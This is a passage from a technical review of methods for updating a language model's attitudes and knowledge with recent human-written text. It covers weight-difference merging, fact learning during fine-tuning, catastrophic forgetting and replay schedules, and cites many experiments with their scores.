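The damage can be much worse. In *IKnow*, Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter assistant version of Llama 3.2 on news articles with the ordinary next-word loss, and its score on questions about the articles fell from 34.7 to 0.2. They ran each experiment only once, and the score didn't collapse when they trained only an adapter or used Qwen3-1.7B. They also avoided the collapse by turning the articles into exercises in which a user asks the assistant to fill in missing words or list the facts in a sentence. This could help when a developer has published only the assistant and not the base model. It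 is unknown whether such exercises would teach attitudes as well as ordinary text does.

The remaining option is to refresh the base model and then add back the weight changes that post-training originally made:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta'_{\text{base}}+(\theta_{\text{post}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

θ stands for all of a model's weights, and θ′ for those of the refreshed base. If one weight was 0.50 in the old base and 0.53 in the old assistant, post-training added 0.03. If the refresh changed that weight to 0.48 in the base, its value in the new assistant is 0.51. The calculation takes no training, but it requires both old models and an unchanged architecture.

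Jindal and colleagues tried this with the same news articles. The table gives their scores in percent after 1 billion tokens.

| Test | Original assistant | Assistant trained directly | Refreshed base plus weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strictest score | 35.3 | 22.6 | 37.5 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| School mathematics, standard scoring | 75.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |
| School mathematics, strict scoring | 75.0 | 55.4 | 49.5 |
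| Average of all tests | 62.9 | 58.0 | 63.1 |

Adding the difference restored almost everything. The exception was the strict mathematics score, which fell by a third. The standard mathematics score fell by only two points, so the model probably still solved most of the problems but presented the answers in a different form.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, found larger losses in some skills. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 on a document about an unfamiliar subject, then added the difference in weights between the original assistants and the original base models. The resulting models answered 77% of questions on the document correctly, while the original assistants answered none correctly. The 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score barely changed (from 69.4 to 69.3), but its scores fell in programming (from 69.5 to 60.4) and tool use (from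 67.9 to 56.5). The 70-billion-parameter model lost about one point in programming and four in tool use. Cao and colleagues suggest that part of the decline occurred because they did not lower the learning rate at the end of training, as is usual.

The method may fail if the base model changes too much. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) warns that simple addition may not work between base models that differ in their starting weights, training or data. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) found that continued pretraining changes weights far more than post-training does, which may move a model too far for adding differences to work well. Training on a small corpus should be safer than switching between releases, and training on 1 billion tokens of news caused few problems.

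### Whether the weight difference carries old values

Adding the weight difference between an old base model and its assistant to a new base probably transfers the old assistant's values, because it transfers the rest of the old post-training. Cao and colleagues added the difference from Llama 3 8B to the newer Llama 3.1 base, and the result scored 28.9 on a hard mathematics test. That is close to the old assistant's 27.6 and far below the 49.7 scored by the assistant Meta built from the newer base. Liu and colleagues' scaling experiment shows that weight changes can also contain political leanings.

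Adding the difference would not necessarily cancel the refresh. Cao and colleagues found that they could closely predict a combined model's test scores by adding the old assistant's gain over its base to the new base's score. In the mathematics example, this gives 11.3 + (27.6 − 10.4) = 28.5, close to the actual 28.9. If the rule also held for opinions, the new assistant would keep the effects of both the refresh and the old post-training. For example, if the old base supported a policy with a probability of 0.40, the old assistant with 0.60 and the refreshed base with 0.50, the new assistant would support it with a probability of 0.70, which is the original 0.40 plus 0.10 from the refresh and 0.20 from the old post-training.

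Adding back the difference might therefore preserve more of a refresh than repeating supervised fine-tuning on the old data, which tends to move a model toward the data's position wherever it starts. But the rule comes from tests of ability, and it can't hold where post-training has pushed an answer's probability close to 0 or 1. Nobody appears to have measured the expressed values of a model built this way.

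A developer could also add back only part of the difference. When Cao and colleagues varied its size from half to one and a half times the original, the models' abilities changed only gradually and usually peaked near the full amount. If old attitudes faded faster than abilities as the difference shrank, adding back less of it would be an easy improvement. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the combined model as the starting point for further fine-tuning. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on current examples could then correct the old attitudes, since that stage seems to affect them most.

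## Experiments on adding new facts, and what they imply for values

A refresh would expose a model to unfamiliar facts as well as new attitudes. Researchers have studied how models learn facts much more closely than how they learn values, and have generally found that a little further training is a poor way to add facts. If the same were true of values, a small refresh would be unlikely to update them.

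### Why new facts are hard to add

Researchers studying this first have to establish which facts a model already has. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) put short factual questions to the base version of PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked each question ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples. They recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers each time, then grouped the questions by how often each kind of answer was correct.

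| Category | Correct answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers ever correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | None | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

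They then fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer sets with different proportions of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts far more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, it began to get questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. When the training set held only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

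A straight line fits the relationship well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |*D*| is the size of the training set, and each *N* is the number of examples of that kind that the model has learned. If half the examples are known facts and the model has learned only those, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6%. Once the model has learned the unknown half too, this drops to 36.4%. Stopping training early prevented most of the drop in accuracy, as did removing the unknown examples. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, and they used supervised fine-tuning on short answers, which is quite different from continual pretraining on articles.

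Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models to predict the next word in invented biographies. The models first learned how common each birthplace, university and employer was overall. Progress then stalled while they developed the attention patterns needed to connect a person's name with that person's details. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words.) The models learned who had studied where only after this stall, which lasted longer when there were more people in the data.

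When training continued on biographies of new people, accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. One reason is that the models were already making confident, wrong guesses about unfamiliar names, which took many steps to correct. The other is that a model stores such details in its feed-forward layers, which work somewhat like a lookup table, and new entries corrupted the old ones. Replaying the original biographies reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the initial drop.

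### Newer evidence on the damage

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the damage from training on new facts depends on the mix of facts as well as the amount. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts about invented people and varied which kinds of fact were new. Even a few new facts did severe damage if the training set had no familiar facts of the same kind, for example when every fact about someone's university concerned a person unknown to the model. As the damage grew, the model's attention to the name in the question fell.

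Training on a small number of familiar facts at the end repaired much of this damage. When those facts made up 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. A developer could finish a refresh with older text for the same reason, but this might also weaken the new attitudes, since the experiments with synthetic documents suggest that the last text has the most influence.

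Zucchet and colleagues, by contrast, found that attention patterns stayed stable and blamed the feed-forward layers. A 2026 experiment mostly supports their account. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues trained different parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same mixture of known and unknown facts.

| Layers trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts outside the training set |
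|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1% | 93% |
| Feed-forward only | 94% | 78% |
| All | 95% | 78% |

Kaplan and colleagues also found that learning about places with realistic invented names, such as "Bergadena", caused errors about real cities like Milan. When the new entries had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million of them, which showed that it wasn't running out of capacity. The damage therefore seems to come from new facts that resemble old ones. Recent news is full of such facts, since it often concerns the same countries and offices as before.

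Their remedy was self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier, frozen copy of itself:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term is the usual next-word loss, the second measures the difference between the two copies' predictions on the training text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduced forgetting of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones almost as well. The damage that Gekhman and colleagues found is therefore largely avoidable. But a change of attitude is a change in predictions, so the penalty might also limit the shift that a refresh is meant to produce. Kaplan and colleagues measured only facts and instruction following.

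The wording of the training text also affects how long a model retains facts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. When they repeated a single statement of each fact, the model by the end answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, it answered 46% correctly. Retention of an earlier fact depended on how the later facts were written, and hardly at all on how the earlier fact itself was written.

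Some of what the model seemed to forget was still in its weights. In O'Neill and colleagues' runs with repeated statements, facts on which the model now failed every question still kept a median of 69% of the original rise in their statements' log-probability. Similarly, in the post-training experiments, scaling down later training brought back an earlier political leaning.

### Expanding a small corpus

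A small corpus may mention a fact only once or twice, but models usually need to see a fact stated in hundreds or thousands of different ways to learn it. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this problem by generating text that states the same facts in more ways. They started with 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. Continual pretraining of Llama 3 8B on these texts alone made it slightly worse at answering questions about them.

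The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and ideas in each document and write about how each pair or group of three was related. This produced 455 million tokens. After training on them, with some replay, Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions answered without access to the documents rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. The gains were log-linear, so each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of points.

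The original model scored 60.4% when it could look up relevant passages while answering, 20.9 points higher than without them. Training on the synthetic text raised its score by 16.7 points, or 80% as much.

Plain rephrasing did much worse. Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrases because accuracy was rising too slowly to justify more. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the paraphrases. Suppose a mayor owns a mill in one chapter of a book, and the mill poisons a river in another. A paraphrase of either chapter repeats one of these facts, but a passage about the mayor and the river has to connect them.

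They also built a simple mathematical model in which knowledge consists of links between such items:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(t)\approx p+C\left(1-\sum_{k}\mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

*t* is the amount of synthetic text, and *p* is the share of links that the source states directly. *C* is the most that the model can gain beyond *p* from links that the source implies. Links are grouped by how quickly synthetic text covers them, with μ(*k*) as the share of links in group *k* and *a*ₖ as the rate at which they are covered. Accuracy eventually levels off at *p* + *C* because rewriting the source can't add links that it doesn't imply.

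The method could help a refreshed model learn recent events, if a developer accepts machine-written text in a corpus meant to be human-written. Whether it would help with values is less clear. Some test questions are about an author's opinions, and a model can answer those correctly without its own views moving closer to the author's.

### Why attitudes may be easier to change than facts

Most of what a model learns from a new corpus isn't factual. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, trained three models, including Llama 2 13B, on up to a million biomedical abstracts, using the next-word loss. To separate the effects of topic, style and facts, they had ChatGPT rewrite documents so that only one of these changed. For example, it rewrote an abstract about a rare cancer as an equally formal one about financial fraud, as a chatty account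 of the same cancer, or as a formal abstract with its facts altered.

Comparing the probabilities of two versions shows how strongly a model favors one style over another:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{style }A)}{p(\text{style }B)}\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log p(x_i^A)-\log p(x_i^B)\right]$$

where $x_i^A$ and $x_i^B$ are the two versions of document *i*. If training raises the average log-probability of the formal versions by 12 and of the chatty versions by 2, the model's preference for formal prose has grown by 10. The same calculation works for topics and for true versus false statements.

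Adapting to topic and style accounted for most of the improvement on biomedical text, and learning facts for only a small part. The models picked up much of the new topic and style from the first 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts, which is less than 10 million tokens. Training a number of weights equal to 0.02% of the model worked about as well for this as training all of them. The models learned facts slowly, and doing so required training many more weights. A higher learning rate strengthened the shift in topic and style but didn't help the models learn facts faster.

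Attitudes may behave more like style. A model trained on text up to 2022 has already seen thousands of arguments for and against immigration, so it can argue either side. To reflect a change in public opinion, it only has to become somewhat more likely to argue one of them. The same leaning also recurs across many documents, while a new minister's name may appear in only a few. The biography results support this, since the models learned how common each university was long before they learned who had attended it, and public opinion on a question is also a proportion.

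This would explain why adapters trained on fewer than 10 million tokens of tweets could follow the public mood, and why training on a few hundred short reactions could shift a model's answers about itself. Neither amount would normally teach a model many new facts.

Zhang and Wu did not measure attitudes, and style is only a partial analogy for them. A style applies to a whole document, but opinion can move left on one question and right on another, so a model has to learn each change separately. The shift in topic and style was strongest in the first ten tokens of a text, where a model has little context. A survey question gives the model plenty of context before it answers, so the shift there may be closer to the weaker one that Zhang and Wu found later in documents. That weaker shift did keep growing with more training text.

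Zhang and Wu suggest using a small adapter to absorb the unwanted shift in topic and style, then subtracting the adapter and leaving the facts in place. If attitudes are stored in the same way as style, subtracting the adapter would also remove much of the benefit of a refresh.

### Bringing out and teaching

Further training can improve a model's answers by making it use material already in its weights (eliciting) or by adding new material (teaching). Eliciting usually takes much less text.

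Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) showed in *Set the Clock* how much recent knowledge fine-tuning can elicit from a model. They collected 20,148 questions whose answers had changed repeatedly since 2000. Llama 2 had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers fit 2019 best. On a 100-point measure of word overlap with the correct answers for 2022, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 17.2. Fine-tuning it on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers raised the score to 27.9.

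Several checks suggest that the fine-tuning brought out facts the model already knew instead of teaching it new ones. The researchers chose training questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly, and took the test questions from different Wikipedia pages. Accuracy improved no more on test questions that resembled the training questions than on the others. Without any change to the weights, a prompt that named the year and included five dated examples raised the score to 27.4. Such failures to recall known facts may be common. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites a finding by Calderon and colleagues that models' factual errors come more from failures of recall than from missing facts.

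Even so, Llama 2 was easier to align to 2019 than to 2022. Zhao and colleagues think this is because its training data contained too little about the most recent years. People keep writing about events long after they happen, so a model's training data has relatively little about the last year before its cutoff.

A model like GPT-6 Astra, whose training data run into 2026, could express an outdated attitude because it fails to use the recent material it has already learned. If so, a few thousand current examples might be enough to correct it. The lag studies found that naming the year barely improved estimates of public opinion, but they did not test prompts with dated examples like those that worked for facts.

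A model whose training stopped in 2022 has no knowledge of later material to draw on, so continual pretraining has to teach it. How much it has to teach depends on the question. The arguments about abortion are mostly old, so recent text only has to supply the current balance between them. On whether schools should let children confide in chatbots, recent text also has to supply much of the subject matter. Testing old and new questions separately would show whether the model had learned new material or only a different balance between familiar arguments.

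### Overwriting established answers

The most direct evidence that continual pretraining can replace one familiar answer with another comes from experiments with misinformation. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-known facts. Some of the text gave a plausible wrong answer, for example that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. It came in five styles, including news reports and forum posts.

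| Share of misleading text | Answers that matched the wrong version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% to 28% |
| 50% | Over 60% for most models |
| 90% to 100% | 79% to 91% |

The largest model was no more resistant than the others. Resistance was higher on questions about dated events and specialist terms than on questions about everyday facts, such as which animal runs fastest.

Some of the answers in the first row may be mistakes that the models would have made anyway, because Churina and colleagues report no run without misleading text. The training also used a lot of text for so few facts. One run lasted at least 11,610 steps of up to 1,024 tokens each, or as many as 12 million tokens. If the run with 10% misleading text was about as long, it included up to 23,000 misleading tokens per fact. A modest refresh corpus might not contain that much text on a given moral question.

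The result is still encouraging for a refresh, because changing "puck" to "ball" is similar to changing "oppose" to "support". The model could already produce both words, and training only had to change which one was more likely. This also means a model could learn a false claim repeated across recent text as easily as a real change in opinion.

The results also depended on the form of the question. In the hockey example, the model gave the wrong answer to fill-in-the-blank and true-or-false questions when only 10% of the text was misleading. It answered a multiple-choice question correctly until 90% of the text was misleading, and a plain question until 100%. Its wrong answers also took on the chatty tone of the training text. A multiple-choice survey might therefore miss a change that shows up in other formats.

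### A new attitude without its reasons

If a model picks up attitudes quickly but learns facts slowly, a refresh could give it an opinion without teaching it about the events behind that opinion. Suppose a model with a 2022 cutoff supports yearly inspections of small ferries with probability 0.40. In 2025 a ferry called the *Marlow* sinks because its owner skipped repairs, and public support rises to 60%. The refresh corpus contains 2,000 documents that take a side on inspections, 1,200 for and 800 against, but only 15 explain why the *Marlow* sank.

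All 2,000 documents are relevant to the attitude, and they might raise the model's support to 0.57. Only 15 of them discuss the cause of the accident. Training might raise the probability of "skipped repairs" as the explanation twentyfold, from 0.001 to 0.02, but a more familiar cause, such as a storm, would still be more probable. The refresh would look successful on a survey because the gap between the model's support and public opinion would fall from 20 points to 3.

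The weakness would appear in conversation. If a user asked why people had come to favor inspections, the model would probably give general arguments from before 2022 or make up a storm to explain the change. If the user asked whether to exempt owners with good repair records, the model couldn't reason from what went wrong with the *Marlow*, as someone who remembered it could. It would have only a general leaning toward stricter rules, and might apply that leaning to boats that nobody is worried about.

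Post-training could make this worse. If the example answers mention the *Marlow*, they contain facts the model doesn't know, and training on such facts led PaLM 2-S to give more false answers. A developer could check which recent events the refreshed base model can recall and build the examples around those. For other events, the assistant could look up news reports when it answers, so the refresh would only have to supply the attitude.

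## Forgetting during continual pretraining and how to limit it

Training on recent text can make a model worse at things the text doesn't cover. After training on news and forum posts, a model might write worse code or make more mistakes in Korean. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and much of the work on continual pretraining tries to prevent it. Most methods keep the model close to its earlier state, which conflicts with the goal of changing its attitudes.

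### How new text interferes with old skills

Each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the current text. That direction comes from the gradient *g*, a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. For a small step with learning rate η, the effect on the loss for some older text is

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

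The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Abbes, Subbaraj et al., 2025) explains that a positive product means learning the new text also helps with the old, while a negative one means it causes forgetting.

Suppose a model with only two weights has learned arithmetic and is now being trained to predict forum posts. Let the loss gradients be (2, 1) for arithmetic and (−1, 1) for forum posts, with a learning rate of 0.1. A gradient step on forum posts lowers their loss by 0.2 but raises the arithmetic loss by 0.1, because the dot product of the two gradients is −1. The conflict comes from the first weight, since increasing it lowers the forum loss but raises the arithmetic loss.

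If replay fills a quarter of the batch with arithmetic, the average gradient becomes (−0.25, 1), and the same step lowers the loss by 0.125 on forum posts and by 0.05 on arithmetic. The model learns the new text more slowly but keeps the old skill.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, produced the same effect in a real model with 2 million parameters. They trained it on addition, then reversing digits, then sorting them, then addition modulo 1000. Its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed each time. Mixing in examples of the earlier tasks, which they sampled from the model itself before each new task, prevented the forgetting entirely.

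### The standard recipe

Most continual pretraining now follows some version of this procedure:

1. Raise the learning rate from the low value at which pretraining ended to about its earlier peak, over roughly the first 1% of the run.
2. Lower it gradually, so that it reaches the low value again as the new text runs out.
3. Throughout the run, fill a fixed share of each batch with text from the original pretraining.

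The usual curve for lowering the rate is half a cosine wave,

$$\eta(s)=\eta_{\min}+\frac{\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}}{2}\left(1+\cos \pi s\right)$$

where *s* runs from 0 at the peak to 1 at the end. With a peak of 0.0003 and a minimum of 0.00003, the rate halfway down is 0.000165.

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) studied the learning-rate steps without replay in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. They took a 410-million-parameter model pretrained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, and trained it on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources. A higher peak learning rate made the model better on SlimPajama and worse on the Pile. At every peak they tried, the model did better on SlimPajama than one trained on it from scratch.

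Raising the learning rate does some damage by itself. When Gupta and colleagues raised it and continued training on the Pile, the loss on the Pile went up, and the model had not recovered after 50 billion tokens.

Ibrahim and colleagues added replay by replacing some of the new tokens with old ones, so every run had the same amount of training. The table gives the final losses of their 405-million-parameter models after an update from the Pile to SlimPajama or to German web text. Before the update, the loss on the Pile was 2.17.

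| Replay share | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama | Pile, after German | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not tested | not tested | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Full retraining on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Even 1% replay prevented about two thirds of the forgetting in the English update, and the model learned the new text almost as well. Ibrahim and colleagues used 5% for English and 25% for German, where the change in data was larger. With 5% replay, a 10-billion-parameter model came within 0.02 of the average loss of a model retrained on all 600 billion tokens, with half as much training.

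These updates used 200 to 300 billion tokens of new text, and the recipe may not work for a small update. In Gupta and colleagues' runs, a model with a constant learning rate did best on the new text for the first 100 billion tokens, and raising the rate helped only later. They suggest stopping a constant-rate run early to adapt a model with little compute and without much forgetting.

### Updating a model month by month

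In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used updates much closer in size to a refresh. They divided web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024 into 114 snapshots, pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on the earliest, and then updated it on each of the others in turn. Each update used about 3 billion tokens in the longer runs and 1 billion in the shorter ones. When half of each update was replayed data and the peak learning rate fell from one update to the next, the model roughly matched a series of seven models retrained from scratch about every two years, while using 2.6 times less compute.

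For updates this short, the best fixed peak learning rate was 30 times lower than in the initial pretraining, and higher rates made every measure worse. Li and colleagues think this result differs from Ibrahim and colleagues' advice because Li's updates were smaller and more frequent. A refresh would probably need a low peak too, although Tice and colleagues got a large shift with 1 billion tokens at the full midtraining rate.

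The table shows how much replay helped with different kinds of text. Each number is the model's excess loss over a model retrained on everything up to July 2024, so lower is better. The test text dates from around each model's latest update, except in the row for earlier web pages.

| Test text | No replay | Half of each update replayed | Equal amounts from every snapshot so far |
|---|---|---|---|
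| Web pages, current | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Web pages, earlier | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Answers to mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| Manuals for NumPy (released 1995) | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Answers on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| Manuals for PyTorch (released 2016) | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |

Replay nearly eliminated the forgetting of earlier web pages and improved results on mathematics and NumPy, an old software library. It worsened results on programming questions and on PyTorch, a newer library, because it gave too much weight to pages written before PyTorch existed. Models mostly retained facts from Wikipedia without replay, perhaps because later pages mention them again.

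As with PyTorch, the older the text in the mix, the less of it reflects changes in attitudes since 2022.

### What changes when the new corpus is small

Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of web text, then trained it for several passes on only 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they added a second term to the loss, but they computed it on old text. For this term, they tried the ordinary next-word loss and a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. Both greatly reduced forgetting when weighted ten times as heavily as the loss on the new text, and the penalty did slightly better. Text generated by the original model worked as well as its real pretraining text.

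That would help a developer who wants to update an open model but doesn't have its training data. When the researchers trained an assistant version of Llama 3.2 to write hardware code, also training with the next-word loss on text from Olmo 3's training data made forgetting worse, while applying the penalty to the same text almost eliminated it.

Replay stopped preventing forgetting when the model had no spare capacity left. A 6-million-parameter model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the same model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could. Olmo 3's larger model was trained on fewer than 200 tokens per parameter, so capacity is unlikely to limit continual pretraining on a small corpus, though thresholds measured on such small models may not apply to large ones.

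Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, borrowed a schedule from flashcard software. It sets each training example's next review sooner if the model predicts the text badly and later if it predicts it well. They tried this with about 32,000 examples of new text from Wikipedia edits. These are the scores, in percent, for the 3-billion-parameter assistant version of Llama 3.2.

| Training | Questions on older Wikipedia text | MMLU | School mathematics |
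|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 57.5 | 77.6 |
| New text only | 43.0 | 51.4 | 38.8 |
| 20% replay, chosen at random | 46.2 | 50.0 | 6.8 |
| 20% replay, scheduled | 51.6 | 57.8 | 76.7 |

Surprisingly, mathematics scores fell far more with random replay of old Wikipedia text than with no replay. Atreya and colleagues don't know why, and they trained each version only once. The model may have stopped giving answers in the expected form, as probably happened in Jindal and colleagues' strict mathematics test. In the same experiments, ordinary training cut a smaller model's score on four-choice questions to 11.7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

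Performance is also sensitive to the replay schedule. The smaller model scored 49.6% on older Wikipedia text with 20% replay, but less than 25% with either 5% or 35%. These results show that even a tiny update can ruin unrelated skills, and that adding a little replay isn't always safe.

Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the amount of forgetting set the amount of replay. At each step they draw twice as many blocks of text as they need, half new and half old, and keep those with the highest scores:

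$$\rho(x)=\ell_{\text{current}}(x)-\ell_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on block *x*. For old text, the reference is the original model, so the score measures forgetting. For new text, the reference is a copy already trained thoroughly on the new corpus, so the score measures how much is left to learn.

The tests used legal and German text, with about 5 billion new tokens and models of 4 to 35 billion parameters. Replay began at zero and rose to between 19% and 32% of each batch. For a 12-billion-parameter model learning legal text, the loss on old text rose by 0.071, compared with 0.125 under fixed 10% replay, and the model learned the new text equally well. For the largest model learning German, the loss on old text rose by 0.024, compared with 0.483 without replay. But fixed 32% replay limited the rise to 0.027, so the method's main benefit is that nobody has to guess the right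 share of replay. Each result comes from a single run.

Because forgetting built up gradually, a short refresh may need less replay than these longer runs. Abbes and colleagues also note that the risk grows with the number of training steps. The half share of replay in *TiC-LM* was meant to limit forgetting over 113 consecutive updates.

### Replay and the attitudes a refresh should change

All of these methods treat any loss of fit to old text as damage. Updating a model's values requires old attitudes to fade while everything else stays, but replaying newspapers from 2015 teaches the model the attitudes of 2015 again.

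Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, argue that replay changes what the model converges to, while penalties for changing the model only affect how fast it converges. They proved this for facts in a simplified one-layer model and tested the proof's predictions in larger models. The evidence on penalties is mixed. In *TiC-LM*, a penalty for departing from the previous month's predictions did not reduce forgetting, but a similar penalty worked well for Kaplan and colleagues.

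If the argument about replay also holds for attitudes, replay would stop a refresh partway. In the simple model used earlier for mixed opinions, the push on an answer disappears once its probability matches the share of relevant text that supports it. With replay, the probability settles at

$$p^*=(1-w)\,q_{\text{new}}+w\,q_{\text{old}},\qquad w=\frac{r\,d_{\text{old}}}{r\,d_{\text{old}}+(1-r)\,d_{\text{new}}}$$

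where *q* is the support for "yes" in each kind of text, *r* is the replay share and *d* is the proportion of each kind that discusses the question.

Suppose support for a view is 40% in the old text and 60% in the new. If both discuss the view equally often, 25% replay leaves the model at 55%, losing a quarter of the shift. If the new corpus discusses it ten times as often, the model reaches 59.4%. A corpus rich in value-bearing text could therefore be mixed with a good deal of ordinary replay and lose little of the shift. Tice and colleagues' late-stage runs fit this, since half of their text was replay and they still shifted the base model further than any other version.

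The adaptive methods could counteract a refresh. As a model drops an old attitude, text that expresses it becomes harder to predict, so both the flashcard schedule and Replay on Demand would replay that text. The effect might be small, since Thede and colleagues score blocks of 4,096 tokens, and a few opinionated sentences would hardly change a block's average.

One possible answer is to replay only mathematics, code and reference works. The *TiC-LM* results support part of this, since mathematics and an old software library both benefited from replay. However, Thede and colleagues found that general web text suffered most from forgetting and mathematics textbooks suffered little, so some of the replay would go to material that needs it least. Mathematics may still need some replay, since Qwen3.5-9B lost about 10 points on reasoning and mathematics questions after learning German without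 it. None of these experiments tested the restricted mix or measured its effect on values.

The mathematics should also come from people. Liu and colleagues found that a model's answers to mathematics questions can pass its political leaning to another model. Replay text generated by the old model could carry its attitudes in the same way, even if the text contained only algebra.

A developer could also keep ordinary replay but remove value-bearing text from it. Li and colleagues propose filtering old snapshots for their most useful knowledge, but they didn't test this and didn't have attitudes in mind. The developer could remove documents that a model flags as taking a side, or only those on questions where surveys show that opinion has changed. The narrower filter would keep far more general knowledge, but either filter could miss the kind of indirect text that Wu and colleagues used to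 shift models' answers.

Researchers have tested smaller updates more thoroughly, though only for their effects on skills and facts. Zhang and Wu found that a tiny fraction of the weights can absorb topic and style, so a small adapter might be able to absorb attitudes too. But when Marek and colleagues used LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, their model learned less and forgot more than with full training. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model still gave the outdated answer to 4% to 10% of questions after its facts were updated with LoRA.

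A low learning rate reduces forgetting more reliably, but Marek and colleagues found that the model then needs proportionally more steps to learn the same amount. With a small corpus, more steps mean more passes through the same text, and the model copies more of it.

Changing the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, can reduce forgetting without replaying old text. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting to the output embeddings (the weights that set each token's score) of tokens that rarely appear in the new corpus. The next-word loss lowers the probability of every token except the one that came next, so a token that never appears keeps losing probability. The researchers' one-line change to the optimizer removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion parameters, without slowing the new learning.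 A corpus of recent English prose would contain few programming symbols or characters from other scripts, so the method might suit a refresh, though Han and colleagues did not measure values.

To test this directly, researchers could train four copies of a base model on the same recent text: one without replay, one with ordinary replay, one with replay of only mathematics, code and reference works, and one with filtered replay. They would then compare the copies' survey answers as well as their skills. Ibrahim and colleagues found that differences between replay shares appear very early in training, so short trial runs could rule out the worst mixtures before a developer uses up scarce verified text.

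## The supply of verifiably human text written since 2022

Updating a model's values this way requires text that people wrote after ChatGPT's release, when a text's date is no longer enough to show that a person wrote it. Plenty of such text exists, but it is mixed with machine-written text, and a developer who demands stronger evidence of human authorship will have less text to use.

### How much recent text is machine-written

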